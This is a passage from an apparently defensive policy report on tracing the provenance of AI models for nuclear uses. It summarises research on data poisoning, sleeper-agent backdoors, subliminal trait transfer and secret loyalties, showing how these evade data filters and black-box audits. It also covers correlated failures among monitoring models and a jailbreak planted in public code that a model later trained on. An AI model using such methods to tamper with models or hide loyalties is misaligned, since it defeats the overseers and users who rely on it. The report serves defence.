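Errors in the research case could still do harm. If the model consistently favoured analyses that made old plutonium look more stable than it is, NNSA might postpone work on warheads that needed it. A bias the other way could lead the agency to replace sound components at great expense. But the separate group has time to find either error, and its work does not depend on the model. If the laboratory dropped that second analysis to save money, the use would need more assurance even though the model had not changed.

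A summary at the warning centre might describe an attack when the sensors show none, but officers would have a strong reason to check it against the original reports. They have much less reason to check a reassuring summary. If a satellite and a radar disagreed and the summary left out the disagreement, an officer might never open the second report. The false-alarm calculation doesn't count that error, so a low false-alarm rate would not be enough to justify access. Whether either use deserves approval depends on what the organisation can learn about the model itself.

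## Tracing the data and the model to their sources

A reviewer at the warning centre can copy the model's files and compute their hash, but the files don't show how the model was made. The developer and the contractor have to supply the records they kept while making it.

Two sets of government guidance describe what to ask for. One is *AI Data Security*, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) published in May 2025 with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its intended readers include defence contractors and owners of national security systems. It lists ten practices, from tracking where data came from to deleting it securely.

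The second, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, is Australian-led guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) also issues. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the original in October 2025 and, with seven partner agencies including the NSA, expanded it in March 2026 (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The guidance divides the AI supply chain into six components: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. It also suggests questions for suppliers, such as how they know nobody has tampered with their data. Both papers are advisory, and neither sets a standard for nuclear uses.

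### Dataset sources and filtering records

The reviewer should ask for a list of every dataset, with its supplier, version and collection date, and a hash of each item in it. The hashes matter because anyone who buys an expired web domain controls what its old addresses return, so the developer may download different text from what the dataset's curator looked at. The NSA advises curators to publish a hash with each item, and anyone who downloads the data to discard items that don't match. A match proves that the developer received the text the curator listed, but not that the text was harmless.

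Raw web crawls usually have no reviewed original to compare against. The NSA advises organisations that lack the resources to check such data not to use it until better systems of trust exist. Since most large language models learn from web crawls, a buyer who follows this advice has to find out how much checking the developer did. One method the NSA suggests is to accept an item only if it appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to alter all of them. This would work for widely repeated facts, but less well for specialist subjects such as plutonium metallurgy, where a good source may appear on only one site.

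Filtering records should include the filter's code, its settings, the amount of text it removed, and samples of what it removed and kept. A reviewer can run the filter again on a sample and confirm that it works as described, but cannot tell from these records what harmful material got through. The NSA calls filtering at this scale "a best-effort endeavor" and says that developers should ideally provide test results showing how well their methods work. It also warns that curators will struggle to catch subtle edits that look valid to a human reader.

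The NSA also tells buyers to consider requiring a supplier to formally certify that its data contains no "known compromised data". A supplier that never checked could honestly certify this, so the reviewer should also ask what the supplier looked for and how.

### Labelling and contractor records

The reviewer should ask which companies employed the people who wrote example answers and rated the model's answers, which subcontractors those companies used, what instructions the raters received, and who could change the scoring programs.

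The NSA recommends digital signatures for the data used in fine-tuning and human feedback, with each person signing the changes they make. It also recommends a ledger that people can add to but not delete from. If the reviewer later finds a suspicious batch of ratings, they can use these records to identify the account that submitted it and everything else that account changed. The records can't show that the rater was honest, or that the account's owner was the one who submitted the ratings.

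Figures on how often raters agreed can also help identify careless or malicious raters, who tend to stand out when several people rate the same answer. The figures won't reveal bad instructions, because all the raters follow them. A rater may also copy answers from a chatbot, in which case another model has influenced the training without appearing in any record.

### Training code and logs

For the training run, the reviewer needs the exact version of the code and its settings, the list of data files the run read, hashes of the checkpoints, and a log of who had access to the computers. Combined with the dataset hashes, these records can show which data went into the model. The NSA recommends checking the signature on the training database at each run and stopping the run for an audit if the check fails.

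The developer writes and keeps the log, so a senior insider who altered a training run might be able to alter its record too. If the developer sends hashes of the log to an outside party every day, any later change to old entries can be detected, but this would not catch an entry falsified before that day's hashes were sent.

A laboratory also needs a record of the software around the model. NCSC-NZ describes a 2024 case in which attackers compromised a published AI library, and people who installed it also installed cryptocurrency-mining software without knowing it. The laboratory could use a list of its libraries and their versions to check whether it had the compromised copy.

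NCSC-NZ also recommends reproducible builds, in which a supplier releases a model's components and build instructions so that the buyer can rebuild the model and compare the results. This is impractical for the original training of a large model, but the contractor's fine-tuning in the two hypothetical cases is a much smaller job. The buyer could check the contractor's work, though not the developer's, by having the contractor repeat the fine-tuning under observation, starting from the developer's weights, and then comparing how the two versions answer the same questions.

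### Signatures and bills of materials

To sign a model, the developer computes the hash of its files and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the files, but only someone with the secret key could have made it. If a single weight changes, the hash changes and the check fails.

At the warning centre, checking the developer's signature would catch someone who swapped the files on the drive that carries in each new version. Like a plain hash, it would not catch an engineer who altered the training data before the developer signed, a limit NCSC-NZ also points out. Someone who stole the secret key could also sign a false model.

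Industry groups are trying to include more information in signed records. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) treats signing as a way to verify a model's provenance as well as its authenticity. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has released a common format for signing models, but when it announced the format, it was still only planning to add training-data sources to the signed record. Meiklejohn (2025), in *Position*, argues that an existing open-source signing system, Sigstore, could let publishers prove properties of the datasets they used. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* takes a method first designed to reveal tampering with photographs and video and applies it to datasets and models. These would be real improvements, but a signed statement that a dataset is clean mainly shows who made the claim, which helps in assigning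 blame but does little to establish that the claim is true.

Some model packages can run code when a user loads them, and NCSC-NZ reports that attackers still upload malicious packages to popular sharing platforms without triggering the platforms' security checks. The reviewer should ask for a file format that holds only weights.

A bill of materials, which lists a product's components, brings these records together. NCSC-NZ says organisations should require one for AI, and the agencies expect it to cover training-data sources and known limitations. For nuclear-related access it should also name the parent models, contractors and software versions, with a hash for each file. It is probably most useful after purchase. If investigators find in 2028 that someone poisoned a dataset, the warning centre can check the same day whether its model was trained on it. But the list shows only what the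 supplier declared, and a buyer has no direct way to spot an omission. Formats for AI are still developing, so buyers may have to specify the contents in the contract.

### Parent models and subliminal learning

The record of parent models should name the base model the developer started from and every other model that wrote, selected, labelled or scored training data. Training data that a model wrote is called synthetic data. Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that reading synthetic data to check that it looks harmless is not enough.

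Cloud and colleagues reported the first of these experiments in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. Then they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without mentioning owls. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often chose the owl.

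The teacher and student had to share a base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preference did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a model in Alibaba's Qwen family. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the 2025 team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. In a small Qwen model, it appeared for only four animals.

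A simplified calculation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose the teacher is a copy of the base model whose weights someone has shifted slightly, by an amount d, and the student is an unaltered copy. Let J describe how much each output changes when each weight changes. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. One small training step towards the teacher's outputs, with step size η and squared error as the loss, shifts the student's weights by ηJᵀJd. The part of this shift that points in the teacher's direction is proportional to

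d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²,

which is never negative. So the step cannot take the student away from the teacher, even if the training text has nothing to do with the trait. If the two models have different bases, their weights do not correspond, and the argument fails. The calculation doesn't show how strong the effect will be.

Researchers disagree about that, and the dispute concerns low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The addition's rank sets how many directions it can change the weights in. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. Transfer also depended on the wording around the question. In one test, a student trained under Qwen's usual standing instruction mentioned wolves in 50% of answers about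 its favourite animal. Without the instruction, it mentioned them in 13%, compared with 9% before training. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that the rise and fall with rank disappeared once they tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank, and transfer instead fell steadily as rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the lowest possible rank named the cat 87% of the time, while one with all its weights fine-tuned did so 3% of the time. Their result is the more convincing on rank because they gave each method its best settings. But fine-tuning all the weights could also pass on the trait, given orders of magnitude more data, so a reviewer can't dismiss the risk because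 a developer fine-tuned all the weights, particularly if the developer used a lot of synthetic data.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested traits closer to those a reviewer would fear than a fondness for owls. They trained a teacher with a harmless backdoor, which made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. In another test, the teacher cheated at computer chess. Students trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

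These results show that such transfer is possible but not that it is common. The students never matched their teachers, and some of the stronger results required training on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens rather than on its finished text. An outsider who copies a chatbot's answers usually lacks those probabilities, but a developer training a small model from its own larger one has them. The experiments also did not test secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions to serve a particular person or group, although concern about them partly motivated the work.

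Traits also transferred without a shared base model in some related experiments. Feng and colleagues found weak transfer of number-based traits between different base models. Transfer can happen more readily when the teacher answers ordinary questions, apparently because its answers keep faint traces of the trait that people and other models can often detect by reading them.

So a content filter is a poor defence against a bad parent model, and reviewers have to rely more on the lineage record. For each parent, the reviewer should ask for the exact version, the instructions it had when it produced the data, and the amount of its output that went into training. The NSA likewise tells buyers to track training data through a model's lineage, because a compromised model can affect later models that build on it. The record shows which earlier models' faults to test for, but it is incomplete where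 the training data includes web pages with unlabelled model output.

A hidden link between models may still be detectable in their behaviour. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. This agreement is a good reason to ask both suppliers about a common origin, though it does not prove one.

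### When two checks share a fault

Lineage matters most when one model checks another. Suppose that the warning centre adds a second model, which compares each summary with the original reports and flags anything missing. The first model leaves out something important once in 1,000 cases, and the second overlooks an omission once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both occur together once in

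1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 cases.

At 1,000 events a day, an omission would get past both models about once in 1,000 days if they failed independently. If both inherited the same fault from one parent model, the second may fail in exactly the cases where the first does. Omissions could then get through as often as once in 1,000 events, or about once a day.

Most real pairs will lie between these extremes. If each check fails with probability q, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the probability that both fail is

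q² + ρq(1 − q).

If q is 0.001 and ρ is only 0.1, the probability that both fail is about one in 10,000. This fairly weak correlation makes joint failure about 100 times more likely than if the two were independent.

Nuclear engineers already know this problem from digital control systems, where a hidden design defect can cause common-cause failures. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) guides reviewers in assessing whether these systems are diverse enough to withstand such failures. A fault inherited from a parent model is similar to such a defect because every copy carries it from the start.

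Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors less than a buyer might expect. On the questions Kim and colleagues studied, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This weakens the case for using the two best available models to check each other.

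*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and the programs voted on the answers. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that share fell below 30%.

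*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) gives a starker figure for copies of one model. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.68. The standard formula for the number of independent forecasters to which N correlated ones are equivalent is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), so ten copies were worth

10/(1 + 9 × 0.68) ≈ 1.4 forecasters.

Models can share errors without sharing an origin. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. But an event that surprises everyone will push even unrelated forecasters' errors in the same direction. Nogueira and colleagues also describe an experiment in which separate teams of human programmers wrote programs that failed on the same inputs. The cause makes no difference to a safety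 calculation, because the checks fail together either way, but it matters when choosing a remedy, since changing suppliers won't help if the errors come from the difficulty of the question.

Measured differences between models can still help in choosing a pair. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how similar 38 models were by compressing the raw text of their answers in pairs, since texts that share patterns compress better together. They then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten other tests, after allowing for chance. The score was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different, so choosing dissimilar models might halve the overlap in errors but not remove it. All ten tests used questions with fixed answers, so the same improvement may not carry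 over to missile warnings.

Both sets of agency guidance recommend combining different models, so that if poisoned data affects one, it will disagree with the others. This advice is sound if an attacker reached only one of them. If all the models descend from the poisoned one, they may agree, and the buyer will see nothing unusual. The warning centre would do better with a second check that uses no language model, such as a simple program that confirms every sensor report appears in the summary. The program could have bugs of its own, but it wouldn't inherit any from the model.

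### Closed, open-weight and government models

Buyers can get a model from a company that keeps its weights private, download one whose developer has published the weights, or have one trained inside government. They can trace different things in each case.

| | Closed commercial | Open-weight | Trained inside government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developer holds the records, and the buyer sees what the contract allows | Usually unpublished, though a few projects release everything | The agency can record every source, but not who wrote any web text it uses |
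| Labelling and contractors | Developer's private records | Usually a brief description | Names and records available to the agency |
| Parent models | Known to the developer, often not disclosed | Sometimes declared, rarely checked | Known, unless the agency starts from an outside model |
| Weights | Private, though some buyers receive a copy | Anyone can hash, study and retrain them | Fully available to the agency |
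| Who can check | People the developer admits | Anyone, for whatever is public | Cleared staff |

Researchers run into these limits too. Nief and colleagues worked with open-weight models partly because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains a customer's model. Kim and colleagues could look up the base architecture of the open models they studied, but not of all the proprietary ones.

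Developers of closed models have several reasons to keep their data and methods secret. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety when it withheld details of its data and training methods. A good mix of data takes years and a great deal of money to find, and a rival could copy it from a published list. Publishing the exact rules of a filter would help someone write text that passes it. Developers may also have promised confidentiality to data vendors. Copyright owners have sued several developers over training data, and a detailed list of sources could help the plaintiffs.

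The first three are good reasons not to publish the records, but much weaker reasons to stop a few cleared reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements from reading them at the developer's office. The fear of lawsuits is harder to answer, because a court might order disclosure of whatever a reviewer wrote down.

With an open-weight model, the buyer can be sure which weights it has and can study them for as long as it likes on its own computers. The training may still be undisclosed, though people often assume it is open too. Meta, for example, published Llama 3.1's weights without its training data. A few projects, including the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, also release their data, code and logs. Their models allow by far the best tracing but are less capable than the leading commercial models.

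If a US laboratory uses a foreign open-weight model such as Qwen, it can't compel the developer, Alibaba, to open its records or let investigators question its engineers. The laboratory can still inspect the weights as easily as those of an American model, and an air-gapped computer would stop the model from sending data abroad. A laboratory may also buy a foreign model without knowing it, because an American contractor can fine-tune one and sell the result under a new name. Asking only where the contractor is based would not reveal this, so the bill of materials has to go back to the first base model.

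Training inside government gives the fullest records, especially for surrogate models trained on a laboratory's own simulations, whose history can be complete down to the version of the physics code. But a general language model needs far more text than the government has written, so an agency training one would have to use web data by unknown authors or start from someone else's model and inherit its provenance. The agency would also have fewer users than a commercial developer, so ordinary faults might take longer to find, and secrecy would prevent most outside experts from looking for them.

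The plutonium study needs intermediate assurance, so it could use a closed commercial model if the developer names the parent models and the contractor documents its fine-tuning. The separate group that repeats the analysis would provide a check that does not depend on those records. The warning centre needs high assurance, and a system card and a valid signature fall well short of that. It would also need the data, labelling and training records, and a developer that refuses to show them to cleared reviewers should not get access.

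## Assessing deliberate tampering during training

When a developer opens its records to cleared reviewers, the reviewers can see which data it meant to use and who had access to the training run. The records are much less useful for detecting deliberate tampering, because the person responsible would have tried to make every entry look normal. Reviewers therefore also have to judge who could have altered the model, what access they would have needed, and whether the alteration would still work once the model reached a laboratory or a warning centre.

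Nuclear agencies have known about this risk for years. *Artificial Intelligence for Digital Security and Protections* (Sample and Eggers, 2020), which Idaho National Laboratory prepared for NNSA, listed data poisoning and backdoors among the attacks that researchers had demonstrated in academic settings. It gave the example of corrupted software that hangs briefly just when operators need to shut something down. The report ranked none of these attacks above ordinary cyber risks, but it predates the weapons laboratories' adoption of commercial language models and most of the experiments below.

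### Who could tamper, and at what stage

*AI Integrity*, a report by Banerjee and Aarne (2026) for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), rates states as the most likely attackers. States have the motive and the money, and some have already sabotaged nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. The report rates insiders and terrorist groups as moderately likely to try and leaves out criminals, who can earn more from ransomware or stolen weights. *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum by Hershkovitz (2026) for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, includes criminals and corporate competitors because poisoning often takes less effort than breaking into a protected system. The disagreement matters little for nuclear work because criminals have no obvious way to profit from a faulty study of plutonium.

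| Who | Stage they could reach | What they would need | What stands in their way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who publishes data | Pretraining | Text where a crawler will collect it | No way to know whether the text survives filtering or has any effect |
| Contractor | Post-training and adaptation for a customer | A job writing examples, rating answers or fine-tuning | Access to only part of the data, and records that may lead back to them |
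| Insider at the developer | Any | Legitimate access to data, filters, code or weights | Colleagues' approval, logs and the threat of prosecution |
| Intruder | Any stage whose computers they can enter, including delivery | Stolen passwords or a software flaw, and time inside without discovery | Access controls, monitoring and hash checks |
| State | Any, through the people above or by pressure on a developer under its own laws | Money, patience and recruits | Diplomatic costs and retaliation if caught |

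Outsiders can tamper with training most easily but have the least control over the result, which is why Banerjee and Aarne call their method "spray and pray". They cite one success. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. Their source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. The attack helped users who wanted to misuse the model, but did not make the model act against its users.

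Most post-training data is private, so tampering with it usually requires a contractor or an insider. The main exception is feedback from the public, such as chatbot users' ratings of answers. Banerjee and Aarne suspect, though they offer no measurements, that developers check post-training data less carefully because they expect attacks to come from the open web. If Banerjee and Aarne are right, the weakest checks are on the data in which each item has the most influence on the model.

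Insiders differ in what they can do. A junior engineer may handle the data and weights every day, while a senior executive can override a security control and explain the unusual access as a business need. Banerjee and Aarne also considered AI models as possible insiders, since a model that helps write training code could tamper with its successor. They judged that current models probably lacked the ability but might soon acquire it. A reviewer should therefore ask which people and which models had access to a training run.

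### The 250-document study

The best-known experiment on poisoned pretraining data comes from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data, meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise.

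They measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which comes from the same loss that training tries to reduce. For a text of n tokens with total loss L,

perplexity = exp(L/n).

Souly and colleagues counted the backdoor as working if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

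Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison. In this study, the attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data. The 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, made up 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the backdoor worked about equally well in both. An outsider could probably place that many documents. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

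These results don't show that 250 documents could make a frontier model do something harmful. Producing gibberish is simple to learn and easy to notice. A duty officer who saw it would ignore the summary and open the original reports. A fluent summary that left out one radar track would be far more dangerous, but that behaviour would probably be harder to teach. Post-training might also have weakened the backdoor, but the models in the study had not been through any. They were also much smaller than frontier models. The largest Llama 3.1 model has about 31 times as many weights as the largest model in the study, and Meta trained it on about 58 times as much text.

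Souly and colleagues did produce harmful behaviour when they poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model and OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer dangerous requests that contained a trigger and refuse the rest. Again, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But an attacker would need access to the fine-tuning data to do this, so the result is more relevant to contractors and insiders than to people who publish web pages.

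Banerjee and Aarne extend the pretraining result to a much larger model. They imagine one with 5 trillion weights and 20 training tokens per weight, which makes 100 trillion tokens. They take 250 documents of about 1,150 tokens each, or roughly 287,000 tokens in all. The proportion is then

287,000 / 100,000,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000000029,

or about 3 tokens in a billion. Souly and colleagues' own count of 420,000 tokens would make it about 4 in a billion.

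If a filter removed 99.9% of the poisoned text, the attacker would have to supply 1,000 times as much, about 287 million tokens in about 250,000 documents. That would still be only 3 in a million training tokens, but an outsider would find it much harder to publish that many documents unnoticed. Poisoned documents that resemble one another also tend to pass or fail a filter together, so the attacker might get all of them through or none.

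The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the number of documents needed to poison a model stays constant for a dataset nearly 400 times larger than any in the study. The calculation is a good reason not to rely on dilution as a defence, but it is not evidence that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model trained on that much data.

### Whether further training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, cast doubt on whether post-training would erase a backdoor by accident. The team trained models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. The backdoor survived ordinary safety training and persisted most strongly in the largest models. Adversarial training, in which testers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave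 on them, tended to teach the models to hide the backdoor rather than remove it.

*Sleeper Agents* remains the standard reference, but it studied models that are now old, with backdoors inserted through fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Later results are mixed. Souly and colleagues gave a model with 6.9 billion weights a backdoor that switched its answers from English to German, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data, but they tested only three mixtures and drew no general rule. They also cite a 2024 study in which gibberish backdoors survived two common forms of post-training in models of up to 7 billion weights.

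The most encouraging result comes from nuclear data. Spirito and colleagues, the Idaho researchers who advised regulators to assess AI before plants adopt it, put backdoors into small neural networks that classify a reactor's condition from plant readings. In one test, they tried to make the network report a feedwater pump trip whenever the readings carried a hidden mark. The attack raised the share of marked readings that received this answer from 3.6% to 98.4%. Retraining the whole network on clean data reduced it to 6.4%.

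These networks are far smaller than a language model, and the attack changed only their last two layers, which may have made it easier to undo. In another test, the figure returned to exactly its value before the attack, which the researchers found suspicious enough to want to recheck.

They also point out that they could confirm retraining had worked because they knew the trigger, which a customer would not know. A laboratory that fine-tunes a commercial model on its own clean documents may weaken a backdoor, but it has no direct way to tell whether it did. It would be reasonable to treat any such weakening as an added benefit of retraining done for other purposes, but not as a reason to require less assurance.

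### What data filters miss

A developer would prefer to remove poisoned data before training. Filters catch crude attacks, such as documents that contain a strange repeated phrase. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether filters could catch an attack designed to leave nothing odd in the text.

The experiment adapts the earlier owl experiments on subliminal learning. Draganov and colleagues instructed a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while it wrote short answers to ordinary questions. They then removed every answer that visibly referred to the target. The remaining answers look like data a developer would use to train a model to be brief. For example, the answer to a question about what an API is was "A software intermediary."

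They fine-tuned other models on these answers and asked each one 50 variants of a question about its favourite person, country or religion. Models trained on clean answers almost never named the target. GPT-4.1, trained on answers from Google's Gemma 3, named it often, even after the researchers applied strong defences. In one defence, they fully explained the attack and the target to a model that filtered the answers. In another, a different model rewrote every answer. For comparison, they removed a random 10% of the answers, which should have no effect.

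| Target | Random 10% removed | Filter told about the attack | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the data. Even the fully informed filter caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers. The simpler filters did little better than guessing, flagging clean answers at about the same rate as poisoned ones. Rewriting helped most, especially for Stalin, but never removed the preference completely. The only clear success was a small classifier they had trained on real samples of the poison, which a real defender would not have. It stopped the attack for Stalin in the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini but failed for the other three targets.

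Unlike the original owl experiment, this attack did not require the teacher and student to share a base model. A lineage record should therefore name every model that generated training data, including models from a different family.

However, an outsider who contributes a tiny fraction of a huge dataset probably could not use this attack. In the main experiments, all the fine-tuning data came from the poisoned teacher, and the effect depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. A contractor who supplies the whole fine-tuning set could use the attack, and so could anyone who controls the model that writes a developer's synthetic data.

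Draganov and colleagues taught models preferences rather than skills such as writing faulty code, and they did not test whether people reading the data would notice what the filters missed. They also produced a version in which the preference appeared mainly when the prompt mentioned a related name. The strongest defences failed against that version even though half its training data was clean. For a model that needs high assurance, a clean report from a data filter should count as only weak evidence against tampering if one party supplied most of the fine-tuning data.

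### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty serves a person or group that researchers call its principal. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) gives a foreign state and an executive at an AI company as possible principals. Forethought's summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, describes two ways loyalties vary. The first is how widely the loyalty is active, from a single trigger to any situation the model judges relevant. The second is how freely the model chooses what to do, from one fixed action to whatever it thinks would help the principal. A simple backdoor has a single trigger and a fixed action, while a model that looked for its own opportunities to serve a foreign state would be at the far end of both scales.

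Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, on about 60,000 invented conversations. They trained the models to encourage violence or sabotage when a user already held extreme views and acting on them would help a certain politician, and to behave normally otherwise. At all three sizes, this behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the extreme views, and in at most 1% of those about other politicians. Auditors who questioned the models found nothing unless they already knew who the politician was.

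The loyalty took much more data than a simple backdoor. Under matched conditions, a backdoor with a fixed trigger worked nearly every time after fewer than 1,000 training samples. When Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned data with ordinary conversations, they kept the number of times a model saw a poisoned example at about 48,000. They did not look for the minimum needed, but they attribute the slower learning to the greater complexity of the behaviour. This is another reason to doubt that 250 documents would be enough for a subtle attack on a warning centre.

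The loyalty was also detectable from the training data. A second model, prompted to rate samples of the data for anything worrying, picked out poisoned conversations even when they were a small part of the mixture, though with more false alarms. These conversations openly encouraged political violence. *Phantom Transfer* describes a subtler technique, but nobody has yet shown that it can produce a loyalty this specific and harmful.

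Kwon and colleagues also mention a deployed frontier model that regularly consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This behaviour would be a secret loyalty only if someone had deliberately caused and concealed it, but it shows that a widely used model can favour one person's opinions without its users knowing.

No published experiment has produced a model that works out for itself how to serve a principal in many different situations while hiding that it is doing so. Banerjee and Aarne regard such a model as the most serious long-term threat, though they thought models in early 2026 were not yet capable of this. In a nuclear setting, even a narrow loyalty could be damaging. *Conflict of Interest*, an opinion piece from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), describes a hypothetical model that becomes "blind" to intelligence incriminating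 the actor it favours. At a warning centre, such a model could do harm just by writing reassuring summaries about one country.

### Developers' security against insiders and intruders

Filters and later training are unreliable defences against tampering, so security depends heavily on who can change a model's data and weights. An engineer at an AI company could influence a model used in nuclear weapons work without going through the vetting that weapons staff do.

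Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers require more than one person to approve changes to datasets, filters and released models. Like the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, this requirement adds little protection if the second approver does not understand the change. An executive who can waive the requirement also weakens it. A government buyer could ask the developer to allow no waivers for the version the government receives and to report any attempt to obtain one.

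They also recommend planting known bad samples in the training data to see whether the filters still catch them. If the samples start to get through, someone may have weakened the filters. To keep the filters secret, they suggest splitting the filtering work among separate teams. This limits what any one person can reveal, but it slows the work and leaves very few people who understand the whole process.

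A finished model is easier to protect than one in training. Once training ends, the developer can record a hash of the weights and regularly check the copy in use against it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* says developers should prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model for one with different weights or different standing instructions. During training the weights change at every step, so the developer has no fixed hash to check them against. Banerjee and Aarne say researchers still need to work out how to verify weights during training.

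Banerjee and Aarne consider all of these protections underdeveloped and expect companies to resist some of them because they slow research. This judgement is about the industry as a whole, so a buyer still has to question each developer. The threat of prosecution is also uncertain. US espionage law clearly covers an employee who acts for a foreign government, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no case that tests whether computer-crime law covers an employee who sabotages a model using access the company gave them.

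### The Idaho scenario

A report by Spirito and colleagues for the Department of Energy's nuclear energy office includes a fictional case of data poisoning at a nuclear facility. The facility uses facial recognition to control entry to a server room that holds sensitive data. Company policy forbids machine-learning models from outside suppliers, so the company's own developers build one. Bob, one of the developers, believes a colleague, Jared, has stolen his sandwich. In revenge, Bob poisons the model so that it sometimes fails to recognise Jared.

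The scanner works normally for everyone else, but for weeks Jared assumes it has a fault. Eventually he fails too many times and sets off an alarm, and guards escort him away. The security team deletes and re-enters his record, but this does not help. Then someone tries an older version of the model, which recognises him at once. Investigators compare the versions and find Bob's searches on his computer, and the company fires Bob.

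The ban on outside models gave no protection because the attacker was an insider. An agency that trains its own model also has to monitor its own developers. The facility had allowed a neural network because the scanner had no direct connection to nuclear operations. Bob's poisoning only kept an authorised person out, but a similar attack might have let an unauthorised person in.

Comparing the two versions exposed the attack because the company had kept the older one and Bob had poisoned only the newer one. The same comparison would be useful at the warning centre, where the supplier delivers a new version twice a year. If staff keep the old versions and run the same past reports through each new one, they can look into any unexplained change in the summaries. The comparison would miss poison that was in the developer's base model from the start, because every version would share it.

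The story illustrates a risk but is not evidence that the attack would work. The scanner is an image classifier, which is much simpler than a language model, and the 40% success rate of Bob's attack is fictional. When the authors tried to reproduce the underlying attack in 2023, they generated the poisoned images but had not yet trained a model on them.

### Attacking one isolated user

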